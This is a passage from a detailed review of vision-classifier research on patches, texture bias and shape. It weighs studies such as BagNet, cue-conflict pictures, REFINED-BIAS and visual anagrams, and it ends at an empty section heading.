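Pneumonia was an exception. The AUROC rose from 0.815 with 64-pixel patches to 0.906 with 256-pixel patches, so the useful evidence apparently spans more than one small patch. Wienholt and colleagues also expect small patches to work poorly for pulmonary congestion, which often shows as an enlarged heart and cloudy areas in both lungs.

Wienholt and colleagues also ran the comparison on everyday photographs labeled for several kinds of object. After the longest training, the patch model found 64% of the objects present, averaged over categories, while the whole-image network found 82%. The patch model was also slightly less likely to be right when it reported an object. The loss is much bigger than on X-rays, although they call the gap in AUROC only slightly larger.

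A shortcut like the one for the tench also appeared in X-rays. In one image that the model wrongly labelled as a collapsed lung, the evidence for that label lay along a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat collapsed lungs. Heatmaps for the whole-image network also highlighted the tube, so seeing the whole image had not prevented the shortcut.

Tree bark suits patches better, since it looks much the same all over the trunk. *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026) reports 88.8% accuracy with 4 patches per picture, 91.3% with 64 and 91.5% with 256. Its model learns how much weight to give each patch instead of taking a plain average. For muscle disease, *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) uses the 33-pixel BagNet as one of two branches, and the other supplies the global view.

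A picture of a dolphin is more like the everyday photographs than like a picture of bark. BagNet could use the dolphin's skin, its eye and the edge of its fin as evidence, but it could not check that the fin is on the back unless the dolphin was small enough to fit in one patch. BagNet scores at chance at telling apart pictures made from the same pieces in different arrangements.

### Do ordinary networks work the same way?

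Unlike BagNet, an ordinary network can use the arrangement of patches in an image. Brendel and Bethge therefore ran several tests on ordinary networks, especially VGG-16, a sixteen-layer convolutional network from 2014.

They first correlated BagNet's logits with VGG-16's. The correlation was 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17 and 0.88 for 33. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because two accurate classifiers will tend to give high scores to the same labels even if the classifiers work differently.

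Scrambled pictures are a better test, because if VGG-16 only collects local features, moving them around should reduce its accuracy only slightly. Cutting a picture into squares and shuffling them creates false edges at the seams, so Brendel and Bethge used a texture-synthesis program instead. It generates a new picture in which VGG-16's filters respond in the same combinations and to the same overall extent as in the original, but not necessarily in the same places. The original's contents appear smeared across the new picture. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the pictures much harder to recognise.

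However, the program builds these pictures from VGG-16's own features, so it preserves the statistics that VGG-16 computes, which may not be the ones a person needs. This makes the comparison with people somewhat unfair. The method also doesn't work with ResNets or DenseNets, which are other deep convolutional networks, so the result covers one old design. Later experimenters shuffled the squares directly and tested both people and newer networks.

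The additivity equation can be tested on any network. Brendel and Bethge divided pictures into a grid and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, which hid about a quarter of the picture. They compared the effect of hiding all these squares together with the sum of the effects of hiding each alone. The two values match exactly in BagNet. In VGG-16, the two values were closely correlated once the squares were more than about 30 pixels wide, so distant parts contributed almost independently. Distant parts interacted more strongly in deeper and more accurate networks, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169.

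Those interactions are evidence against the idea that deeper networks just add up patches, but they could arise without the networks checking how parts are arranged. Suppose one visible wheel raises a network's score a lot and a second adds little. Hiding either wheel alone would hardly change the score, but hiding both would lower it by much more than the sum of the two separate changes, even if the network doesn't record where the wheels are.

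Brendel and Bethge also used heatmaps from the 17-pixel BagNet to choose which parts of a picture to hide from other networks. They masked the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels with the most evidence, about 13% of the picture. The average probability of the original top label fell to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. Masking squares chosen by four standard methods, which had access to the inside of each network, lowered the probability less in nearly every case. Ordinary networks evidently depend on many of the same parts of the picture as BagNet. But hiding the flukes would also lower the probability in a network that checked whether they were in the right position.

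Brendel and Bethge conclude that many networks trained on ImageNet follow a similar strategy "at least in part". This holds best for VGG-16 and less well for deeper networks. They also conclude that ImageNet alone doesn't force a network to learn more, which is well supported because BagNet does so well without using the arrangement of patches.

Newer designs differ more from BagNet. Many modern classifiers also average over locations just before the label, and Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, shows that their logits are exactly the mean of local logits, as in BagNet. But by then each location has received information from other parts of the picture. In Swin and MaxViT, two networks that use attention, the object's label ranked first in at least one location outside the object's bounding box in about 90% of pictures. When Karjauv covered the object, the figure fell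 to 36% for Swin and 38% for MaxViT, so much of the evidence in the background had come from the object. In a ResNet-50, the figure fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%.

Training also affects how a network uses patches. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) looks for the smallest sets of patches that keep a network nearly as confident as the full picture does. Some networks need several parts together, while others need only one of several small sets. Transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network behave more like the second group. A result about VGG-16 is therefore a poor guide to transformers in general, or even to all transformers of one size.

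### Confident answers from 5% of a picture

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for scattered pixels, rather than small patches, that would keep a network confident. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a ten-label relative of CIFAR-100 that also uses 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Starting from a full picture, their program masked one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its own answer. They stopped when 5% of the pixels were left, about 51 out of 1,024.

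A ResNet-18 got 95.2% of the full pictures right and 94.8% of the remnants. On average it was slightly more confident about the remnants. Four people labelled a sample of such remnants and got 19.2% right, compared with 10% expected from guessing. When Carter and colleagues kept a random 5% of pixels instead, the network did no better than guessing.

On ImageNet, the same search would have taken about 4 billion runs of the network per picture, so the researchers used a faster method that masks 100 pixels at a time. The Inception v3 network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to stay at least 90% confident. These pixels often lay outside the object. In a picture of a pizza, for example, they traced the plate and the table.

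*Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, an MIT EECS news article about the study, highlights that a classifier can be over 90% confident using mostly the borders of images. This is true of the pixels the search found, but other pixels might have worked equally well. On CIFAR-10, the faster method also favoured the edges, while the slower one found different subsets of pixels for the same networks. Both methods find pixels that are sufficient for a confident answer, but they don't show which pixels the network relies on when it has the whole image.

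The remnants were also specific to one network. One ResNet-18 classified them with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet-18 with different random starting weights reached only 25.8% on the same remnants, and VGG-16 reached 27.5%. If the remaining pixels were simply good cues for "ship" or "frog", a second network with the same design and training pictures should have done better.

Carter and colleagues reply that new networks they trained on only the remnants did well on remnants of test pictures, even when a different type of network had selected the pixels. They take this as proof that the remnants contain real patterns in the data. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

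| Network that chose the pixels | Its own accuracy on full pictures | New ResNet-20 on the remnants | New ResNet-18 on the remnants | New VGG-16 on the remnants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG-16 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Accuracy depends much more on which network chose the pixels than on which network learned from them. A ResNet-20 reaches 94.9% accuracy on the 5% of pixels chosen by a ResNet-18, compared with 92.5% on complete pictures. Throwing away 95% of a picture can't add information about what it shows, so the choice of pixels probably encodes the ResNet-18's answer, and the ResNet-20 learns to read it.

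Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe how this can happen in retraining tests generally. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and a program masks the object. A new network can get the answer from the position of the mask alone. Carter and colleagues chose pixels to support the first network's predicted label, in both the training and test pictures, so their choice of pixels could leak the label in the same way.

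Random pixels avoid this problem, because no network chooses them. An Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of each ImageNet picture's pixels put the correct label first for 64.5% of pictures, compared with 71.4% for one trained on the chosen 10% and 77.2% for one trained on full pictures. But a random tenth of the pixels, if scattered evenly, would still show the outline of a dolphin. Inception v3 takes pictures 299 pixels on a side, and a tenth of those pixels would fill a picture about 95 pixels on a side, which has about nine times as many pixels as a CIFAR photograph.

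## Pictures with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant

BagNet shows that small patches hold enough information to classify most ImageNet pictures. An ordinary network can use both the patches and the outline, and in normal photographs both indicate the same label, because a cat's outline nearly always contains cat fur. An experimenter needs pictures where the two indicate different labels, such as a picture of a leopard print sofa, to find out which one determines the network's answer.

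### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures of this kind for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, a study of convolutional neural networks (CNNs). They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bear, bottle and clock, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The elephant texture was a close-up of elephant skin. Bottles have no such skin, so the bottle texture was a picture crowded with bottles. They used only photographs and textures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so a network could not fail later merely because it couldn't recognize elephant skin.

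A program then merged one object with one texture by a method called style transfer, which adjusts the pixels until a convolutional network's responses meet two conditions. The responses at each place in the picture should resemble those to the cat photograph, which keeps the cat's contours in place. Pairs of filters should also respond together as strongly, averaged over the whole picture, as they do for the elephant skin, which spreads the skin's pattern everywhere. The program made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis excluded the 80 of these 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category.

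Ten people judged the pictures in a dark cabin. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds (the figure in the appendix; the main text gives 300), followed by a patch of visual noise to limit further processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture and stated that there was no right or wrong answer. The four networks got the same pictures, and the researchers translated their ImageNet labels into the 16 categories, so that "tabby" counted as "cat".

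The score they computed is now called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. "Knife" would be neither, so it would be left out of the score.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For one picture of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, "indri" (a kind of lemur) 26% and "black swan" 10%. Much deeper networks showed a similar preference for texture, and so did a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

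Geirhos and colleagues also tried simpler pictures with almost no texture. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings of edges. But networks tend to do badly on any pictures that differ greatly from their training photographs, so these failures may have had little to do with shape. The merged pictures still have the fine detail of a photograph, so the researchers gave them more weight.

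### Outlines, glass animals and saw teeth

The same difficulty affects the experiments in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). Baker, Lu and colleagues gave VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of another object. The network's first answer matched the shape 5 times and the surface 4 times. For most pictures it matched neither, as when the network classified an aeroplane covered in otter fur as a hatchet.

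However, Baker and colleagues found that the shape label had the higher probability of the two for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. One explanation they offer is that a sofa can have any fabric while a leopard's fur hardly varies, so training would teach a network to rely on surface more for leopards than for sofas. Another is that animals bend, so their outlines are less reliable than a hammer's.

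VGG-19 mostly failed when the surfaces of objects were removed or replaced. Its first guess was wrong for all 20 glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings. Its first or second guess was "envelope" for 14 of the outlines, presumably because envelopes are white with thin dark lines. It did better on solid black silhouettes, with the right label among its top five guesses for 20 out of 40, but this fell to 9 when the silhouettes were red. The network almost certainly used contours to recognise half of the black silhouettes, but the drop for red ones shows that it did not rely on contours alone.

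Baker and colleagues then tested which contours mattered. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised, including a camel, a violin and a hammer, and made two altered versions of each. In one, they moved the parts around, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most local curves. In the other, they kept the overall shape but cut saw teeth into the edge.

| | Parts rearranged | Saw-toothed edge |
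|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, right label in top five | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People, one second to look | 23% | 92% |
| People, unlimited time | 37% | 97% |

Testing one network on six silhouettes provides limited evidence about deep networks in general. The saw teeth also introduced a new feature. VGG-19 often answered with curly-haired dogs such as poodles, so it was responding to the teeth as well as missing the smooth edge. The rearranged silhouettes are stronger evidence. They had no texture, and the network still named five of them with the parts in the wrong places, so it must have used local shape, the contours of small parts.

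### How training changes the preference

If a network prefers texture because texture is enough to classify ImageNet pictures, then removing that cue during training should change its preference. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by repainting every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A repainted lemur keeps its contours, but its fur may become brushstrokes that are no more typical of lemurs than of other objects.

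The repainted set, Stylized-ImageNet, is harder to classify than the original. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on it had the right label among its top five 79.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for one trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet scored only 16.4% on the repainted pictures, whereas the one trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Training on the repainted pictures instead of the ordinary ones raised the network's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

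BagNet's accuracy fell much more, from 70.0% on ImageNet to 10.0% on the repainted set with 9-pixel patches. With 33-pixel patches it still scored 48.9% on the repainted set, although it can't combine information over long distances. For nearly half of the repainted pictures, then, pieces of contour that fit in a small patch were enough. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the repainted set forces a network to combine information over long distances, which is too strong.

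The network trained on repainted pictures was also more robust to most of the noise and distortion that the researchers tried. But on a standard benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, its error was 77.3, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary network. Training on both repainted and ordinary pictures lowered the error to 69.3.

A less drastic change to training also increases shape bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) suggests that the main cause of texture bias is a routine training step called random cropping. At each pass, the training program cuts a random rectangle out of the picture, sometimes as small as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A crop that small may show a cat's flank but not its outline, and the network is still trained to label it "cat". Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape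 bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, though ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Hermann and colleagues then added ordinary variations to half of the training pictures. Each row of the table also includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
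| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to three quarters of pictures | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The last network classified images by shape more often than by texture, although it was trained without any paintings. It also classified 30.5% of hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories correctly, compared with 22.4% for the standard network, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 5.5 points lower.

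The design of these networks did not prevent them from using shape. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet from scratch on large letters made up of small letters, both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The large and small letters differ only in size, so this is a fairer comparison than a cat's shape against an elephant's skin.

Even a network that labels a picture by its texture may contain information about its shape. Hermann and colleagues froze two ImageNet networks and trained a simple classifier to predict the shape category of the conflict pictures from the networks' inner layers. The classifier was right 77.9% of the time for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In ResNet-50, accuracy dropped after the step that averages over locations. The presence of shape information meets the first of Freiesleben's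 two conditions for representing a concept, but for most of these pictures the shape apparently affected the label too little to meet the second.

### Objections to the conflict pictures

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original experiment's conclusion. One of its three objections is that the texture images also contain shape and colour cues. A "chair texture" made from many chairs includes their legs and backs. A boat painted with this texture therefore contains bits of chair outline and chair colour, and a network that labels it "chair" may be relying on those.

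They also object that the texture covers more of the picture than the shape does, because style transfer spreads it over the background as well as the object. Suppose a picture is divided into 36 equal squares, with elephant skin in all of them and the cat's outline in 12. If a network weighted each square of skin and each square of outline equally and added them up, the total for the elephant would be three times the total for the cat. The network would look biased towards texture even though it gave texture no extra weight.

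The final objection is that people answered by clicking on small silhouette icons, which could have biased an undecided person towards shape.

The earlier experiments offer some support for the point about room. Geirhos and colleagues ran a control in which the texture filled only the silhouette, on a white background, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Baker and colleagues used similar pictures, and VGG-19 leaned towards shape for most of the man-made objects. Geirhos and colleagues also found that people still leaned clearly towards shape when told to ignore it and click on the texture. But those people were looking at the same icons, so this control doesn't answer the objection about the icons.

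Burgert and colleagues also think that a forced choice doesn't measure how much a network depends on each cue. A network may pick the elephant because the skin is the more conspicuous cue in that picture, and still depend heavily on contours in everyday photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy was left.

### Weakening one cue at a time

They used 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disturb the overall shape, and used a six-by-six grid to disturb local shape. They disturbed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps strong edges, and colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose from a list of written names or pressed a "not clear" button.

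The first column below gives plain accuracy. The others give the share of that accuracy left after each change.

| | Original | Overall shape disturbed (9 pieces) | Local shape disturbed (36 pieces) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95% | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93% | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
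| EfficientNet | 86% | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 94% | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training makes them depend on it less. CLIP, which learned from captions, came closest to people. The standard vision transformer did about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training, so attention alone doesn't explain the improvement.

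Comparing 80% with 28% is not quite fair, because the two changes differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape information. Shuffling 36 pieces left the texture intact but preserved only 18% of the shape information. ResNet-50 therefore kept 80% of its accuracy with about half of the texture left, and this test did not measure how much it would have kept with none. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue, and that removing one completely while sparing the others is unattainable.

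They name other limits. The changes leave artefacts of their own, such as the edges between shuffled pieces. Some of the newer networks were trained on pictures with similar damage, such as missing rectangles, which could explain part of their advantage. Brief glimpses with 16 possible answers are also weak evidence of how people see in daily life.

The scoring was also stricter for networks than for people. A network's answer counted only if the right category had a probability above 50%, whereas a person just had to pick the best name. When the researchers instead counted the network's highest-scoring category as its answer, the 28% rose to 36%. ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, went from 65% to 75%, about the human level.

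### What the 28% means for adding up patches

The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so a six-by-six grid gives pieces about 37 pixels on a side. If a network only collected evidence from each of these 36 pieces separately and added it up, shuffling them would not change the total, and the network would keep all of its accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 kept 28%, or 36% with the more lenient scoring, so it clearly does not work this way.

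BagNet would not keep all of its accuracy either, because its patches overlap and many would cross the cuts. Along one side of a 37-pixel piece, a 33-pixel patch has only 5 positions that avoid the cuts. Across the whole width of the image, that makes 30 of 192 positions, or 16%, and about 2% when the patch must also avoid the cuts along the height. By the same calculation, 37% of 17-pixel patches and 65% of 9-pixel patches would avoid every cut. A large drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that a network does not add up very small patches, but a network that adds up patches of 33 pixels or more could show a large drop too.

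This result is stronger evidence against the idea that the network recognises animals by their skin or fur. A piece 37 pixels wide still shows the fur, and the shuffled picture has as much of it as the original. If fur were enough to recognise an animal, ResNet-50 should have done far better on the shuffled pictures.

The three-by-three grid suggests how large the useful pieces are. Its pieces are about 75 pixels wide, and ResNet-50 kept 83% when they were shuffled. If a dolphin spans the whole photograph, one piece might contain most of the head or both flukes, while the finer grid would cut up these parts. On the scale from surface features to principles, these results fit a network that adds up whole parts better than one that adds up local cues, but they don't show that it checks how the parts are arranged. People kept 97% with the nine pieces shuffled, though they know where a dolphin's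 head belongs. Anyone who sees the head can name the animal without checking its position, so this test can't distinguish a viewer who knows the arrangement from one who doesn't.

Some of the accuracy lost to shuffling came from the lines where the pictures were cut. Burgert and colleagues drew the grid lines from shuffled pictures onto unshuffled ones, and the basic ResNet-50 scored 81% with a four-by-four grid and 54% with an eight-by-eight one. On pictures that were actually shuffled, it scored 55% and 7%. They didn't run this control for a six-by-six grid, but the lines probably account for a fair part of the loss there too. VGG-16 lost only about 11 points on Brendel and Bethge's smeared pictures, which had no such lines but preserved the network's own features.

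### What a ratio hides

In March 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, turned to the shape bias score itself. Imagine one network that answers by shape on 8% of the conflict pictures and by texture on 2%, and another with 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%:

8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8

The second network recognises ten times as many shapes. Because the score is a ratio, it can also rise without any improvement in shape recognition if texture recognition gets worse. In Hermann and colleagues' table, shape recognition did improve, with shape answers more than tripling, but the score alone would not have shown this.

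Kim and colleagues also measured how well people and networks could recognise each cue in the conflict pictures when asked for it. They then built their own set, REFINED-BIAS, from 6,000 photographs in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and a program drew the contours of these objects in white on black. The other ten have a distinctive surface, such as strawberry and cheetah, and the program cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. No picture contains conflicting cues. The table shows how often people and ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named each cue correctly. The networks chose from all their labels.

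| | People, shape | People, texture | Networks, shape | Networks, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict pictures | 78% | 42% | 4% | 21% |
| REFINED-BIAS | 99% | 87% | 46% | 63% |

These figures change the meaning of the original human result. People chose shape 95.9% of the time when they chose either cue, but in many of the pictures they may not have been able to make out the texture. Some of what looked like a preference was probably an inability to read the other cue. The networks' figures are a problem too, since the shape bias of a network with 4% shape answers rests on a small and possibly odd selection of pictures. (Letting the networks choose only among the 16 categories raises their scores to 20% and 30%.)

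REFINED-BIAS still includes a ratio, but it also reports a separate sensitivity to each cue. For every picture, it divides 1 by the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. The sensitivity is the average of these scores over the pictures.

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored almost the same for shape (0.56) and texture (0.57), while BagNet with 33-pixel patches scored 0.24 for shape and 0.80 for texture. If ResNet-50 worked in roughly the same way as BagNet, its texture score should also have been much higher than its shape score.

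Training can affect the two measures in opposite ways. One modern recipe raised ResNet-50's shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.85 but lowered its shape bias on the conflict pictures from 22% to 20%. A ResNet-50 trained to withstand tiny adversarial changes to its pictures had a shape sensitivity of only 0.43, but its shape bias was 74%, which made it by far the more human of the two models on that older measure.

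The new measurements also weaken a practical claim of the original study. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on repainted and ordinary pictures, then on ordinary ones again, and it beat the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 0.6 points. They took this as a benefit of relying on shape. But Kim and colleagues measured that network's shape bias on the conflict pictures at 23%, almost the same as the standard network's. The gain in accuracy can't have come from a stronger preference for shape, though the network's shape sensitivity had risen to 0.68.

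REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shapes and textures come from different categories, so equal scores do not mean that a network relies equally on the shape and texture of a single cat. The researchers chose categories with unusually distinctive shapes or textures, and found mixed results with less distinctive ones. They also acknowledge that their textures may retain traces of shape.

Kim and colleagues also criticize the suppression test because it did not detect a clear shift towards shape in networks whose training was supposed to produce one. That objection is good only if the training had the intended effect, which is what such a test is meant to find out.

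### What remains of texture bias

The original observation has held up. Kim and colleagues got 22% for ResNet-50 on the conflict pictures, the same as Geirhos and colleagues. When a texture fills a picture and contradicts the outline, convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training follow the texture much more often than people do. Part of this gap comes from how the pictures were made, but nobody has worked out how much.

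Calling these networks "biased towards texture" is fair when shape and texture conflict, but misleading if it suggests that they recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture. ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when an image's textures were intact but its contours were broken up, and it recognised contour drawings about as well as patches of surface.

The preference for texture isn't built into convolution either, although *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) still describes it as inherent to the architecture. Hermann and colleagues raised the shape bias of the same ResNet-50 design from 19.5% to 62.2% by changing its training. A version with attention in place of every convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, slightly below the convolutional version's 23.2%. The preference also depends on what the pictures show. Burgert and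 colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs depended heavily on texture, which makes sense for fields and housing estates, and that those trained on medical images often depended on colour.

### Does preferring shape amount to grasping a principle?

Texture is sometimes a better cue than shape. Sawada and colleagues compared a standard network with one whose filters spread over a wider area, which makes it rely more on shape. The second network was about 3 points better on sketches and 2 on silhouettes, but it scored only 45.0% on dog breeds, compared with 71.5% for the standard network. Many breeds have nearly the same build and differ in their coats, so a network that has learned what separates them should rely on fur.

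A conflict picture also has no correct label. In the causal graph for a photograph, being a cat causes both the body plan and the fur, so no real animal would produce a picture with a cat's contours and an elephant's skin. This means the picture doesn't show a cat with one misleading feature. People who answer "cat" are following a human habit, which is interesting for anyone who wants machines to see as people do but is weaker evidence about whether a network has learned what makes something a cat.

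A high shape bias doesn't require any such knowledge either. In Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer predicts the label, but contours still do. A network trained on it learns to use contours because they lower the penalty, just as an ordinary network learns to use fur. The contours could therefore be surface features too.

A shape answer doesn't show how much of the shape the network used. "Cat" counts as a shape answer whether the network used the whole animal's outline or only two pointed ears. For a dolphin, the edge of one fin might be enough. Baker and colleagues' rearranged silhouettes and BagNet's 48.9% on repainted pictures both suggest that contours this small are often enough, and neither result requires the network to use the position of the fin on the dolphin's body.

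## Pairs of pictures made from the same pieces

Shuffling the pieces of a dolphin photograph can leave the head whole, and the head may be enough to identify the animal. Testing whether a network can use the arrangement of an animal's parts therefore requires pictures that nobody could label correctly from the parts alone.

### Silhouettes with the lower half reversed

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) cut silhouettes of animals along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves, so that a bear's head might end up above its hind legs. These "Frankensteins", as Elder calls them, keep the small contours of the original but have some of them in the wrong places. The altered silhouettes confused people but not convolutional networks, as York University's *Study* (2022) reports. Changing the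 networks' design and training to make them more like a brain did not make them sensitive to the arrangement of the contours. Elder guessed that networks would have to learn a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

This agrees with Baker and colleagues' finding that VGG-19 could still name most of their rearranged silhouettes. But a correct label for a rearranged picture shows only that the network didn't need the arrangement for that picture. The network might be able to use the arrangement when the parts alone don't determine the label. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, add that the flip doesn't change a symmetrical outline and that black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. They built a test that avoids these problems.

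### Sixteen squares, two animals

The pictures come in pairs made from the same pieces, just as "listen" and "silent" are made from the same letters. In one pair, the same sixteen squares form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network that scored each square separately and added up the scores would give both pictures the same label, so it could be right about only one.

The pairs come from a diffusion model, which makes a picture out of random noise. At each of many steps, the model estimates which part of the current image is noise, given a text description, and removes a little of it. Doshi and colleagues used two descriptions at once, one of a wolf and one of an elephant, both painted in a simple black texture on a grey background. Each step went as follows:

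1. The model estimated the noise in the current image, using the description of the wolf.
2. The program put the squares into the second order, and the model estimated the noise again, using the description of the elephant.
3. The program moved the squares of the second estimate back into the first order and added the two estimates together.
4. It removed a little of this combined noise.

The image therefore became more like a wolf in one order and more like an elephant in the other. A second diffusion process enlarged the result to 256 by 256 pixels, so each square is 64 pixels wide.

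The set has 72 pairs and nine animals: bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. For each animal, the researchers took the network's highest logit among the matching ImageNet labels, such as the five kinds of cat, and counted the animal with the highest value as the answer. The network therefore never had to prefer "wolf" to "sofa". The configural shape score is the share of pairs for which the network gets both pictures right:

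configural shape score = pairs with both pictures right / all pairs

Random guessing would score about 1.2% (1/9 × 1/9). A network that only added up squares would score zero, even if it got one picture right in every pair.

The pictures in a pair are not perfectly matched when they reach a network. The researchers cropped each picture to 224 pixels, which takes 16 pixels off every side, so a square at the edge of the wolf loses a strip that it may keep in the middle of the elephant. The joins between squares also differ, because a random reordering preserves on average only about one of a picture's 24 joins. A network could in principle recognise the wolf from short contours that run across the joins, a strategy the researchers call "border hacking".

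BagNet adds up evidence from small overlapping patches, many of which cross the joins, so it should have scored well if border hacking worked. Its three versions got only one, two and four of the 72 pairs right. Four is a little more than guessing would usually produce, so the joins or the trimmed edges may help slightly. But BagNet's largest patch is about half as wide as one square, so its low scores don't rule out cues that span two or three neighbouring squares, such as a trunk hanging from a face.

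### Scores for 86 models

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids. The table shows some of them. ImageNet accuracy here is the share of pictures for which the network ranked the correct label first.

| Model | Main training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Labels | 41.38% | 2.78% |
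| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Labels | 55.08% | 1.38% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labels | 61.28% | 5.5% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | Pictures alone | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Pictures with text | 74.96% | 77.78% |

SigLIP is a relative of CLIP, and DINOv2 is a transformer trained on pictures without labels or captions. The researchers used a version of DINOv2 with an added classifier, which was trained on labels. SigLIP has the same basic design as the transformer trained on labels and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP got 56 pairs right and that transformer got 17. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 12.

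The researchers also tested people. They saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, then visual noise for half a second, and then chose one of nine icons. The best models came close to the human score, though people might have done better with more time.

A network can also score low because it has trouble recognising these black paintings, even if it is sensitive to arrangement. If it got each painting right 49% of the time, independently of its partner, it would get both right in 0.49 × 0.49 of the pairs, or 24%, about the same as the transformer trained on labels. By the same calculation, SigLIP's score would correspond to 88% on single pictures. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences in exposure to paintings, since SigLIP's web training data may well include more of them than ImageNet does. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks can classify single pictures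 from the set. That rules out total failure on the style, but how much the style affects the scores still depends on how often each network gets single pictures right.

The number of pairs is less of a concern, because when the researchers made 1,440 pairs and retested all 86 models, the new scores correlated almost perfectly with the old ones (r = 0.99). But the new pairs are the same kind of anagram, so any peculiarity of the method would affect both sets.

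### Shape bias is a poor guide to the score

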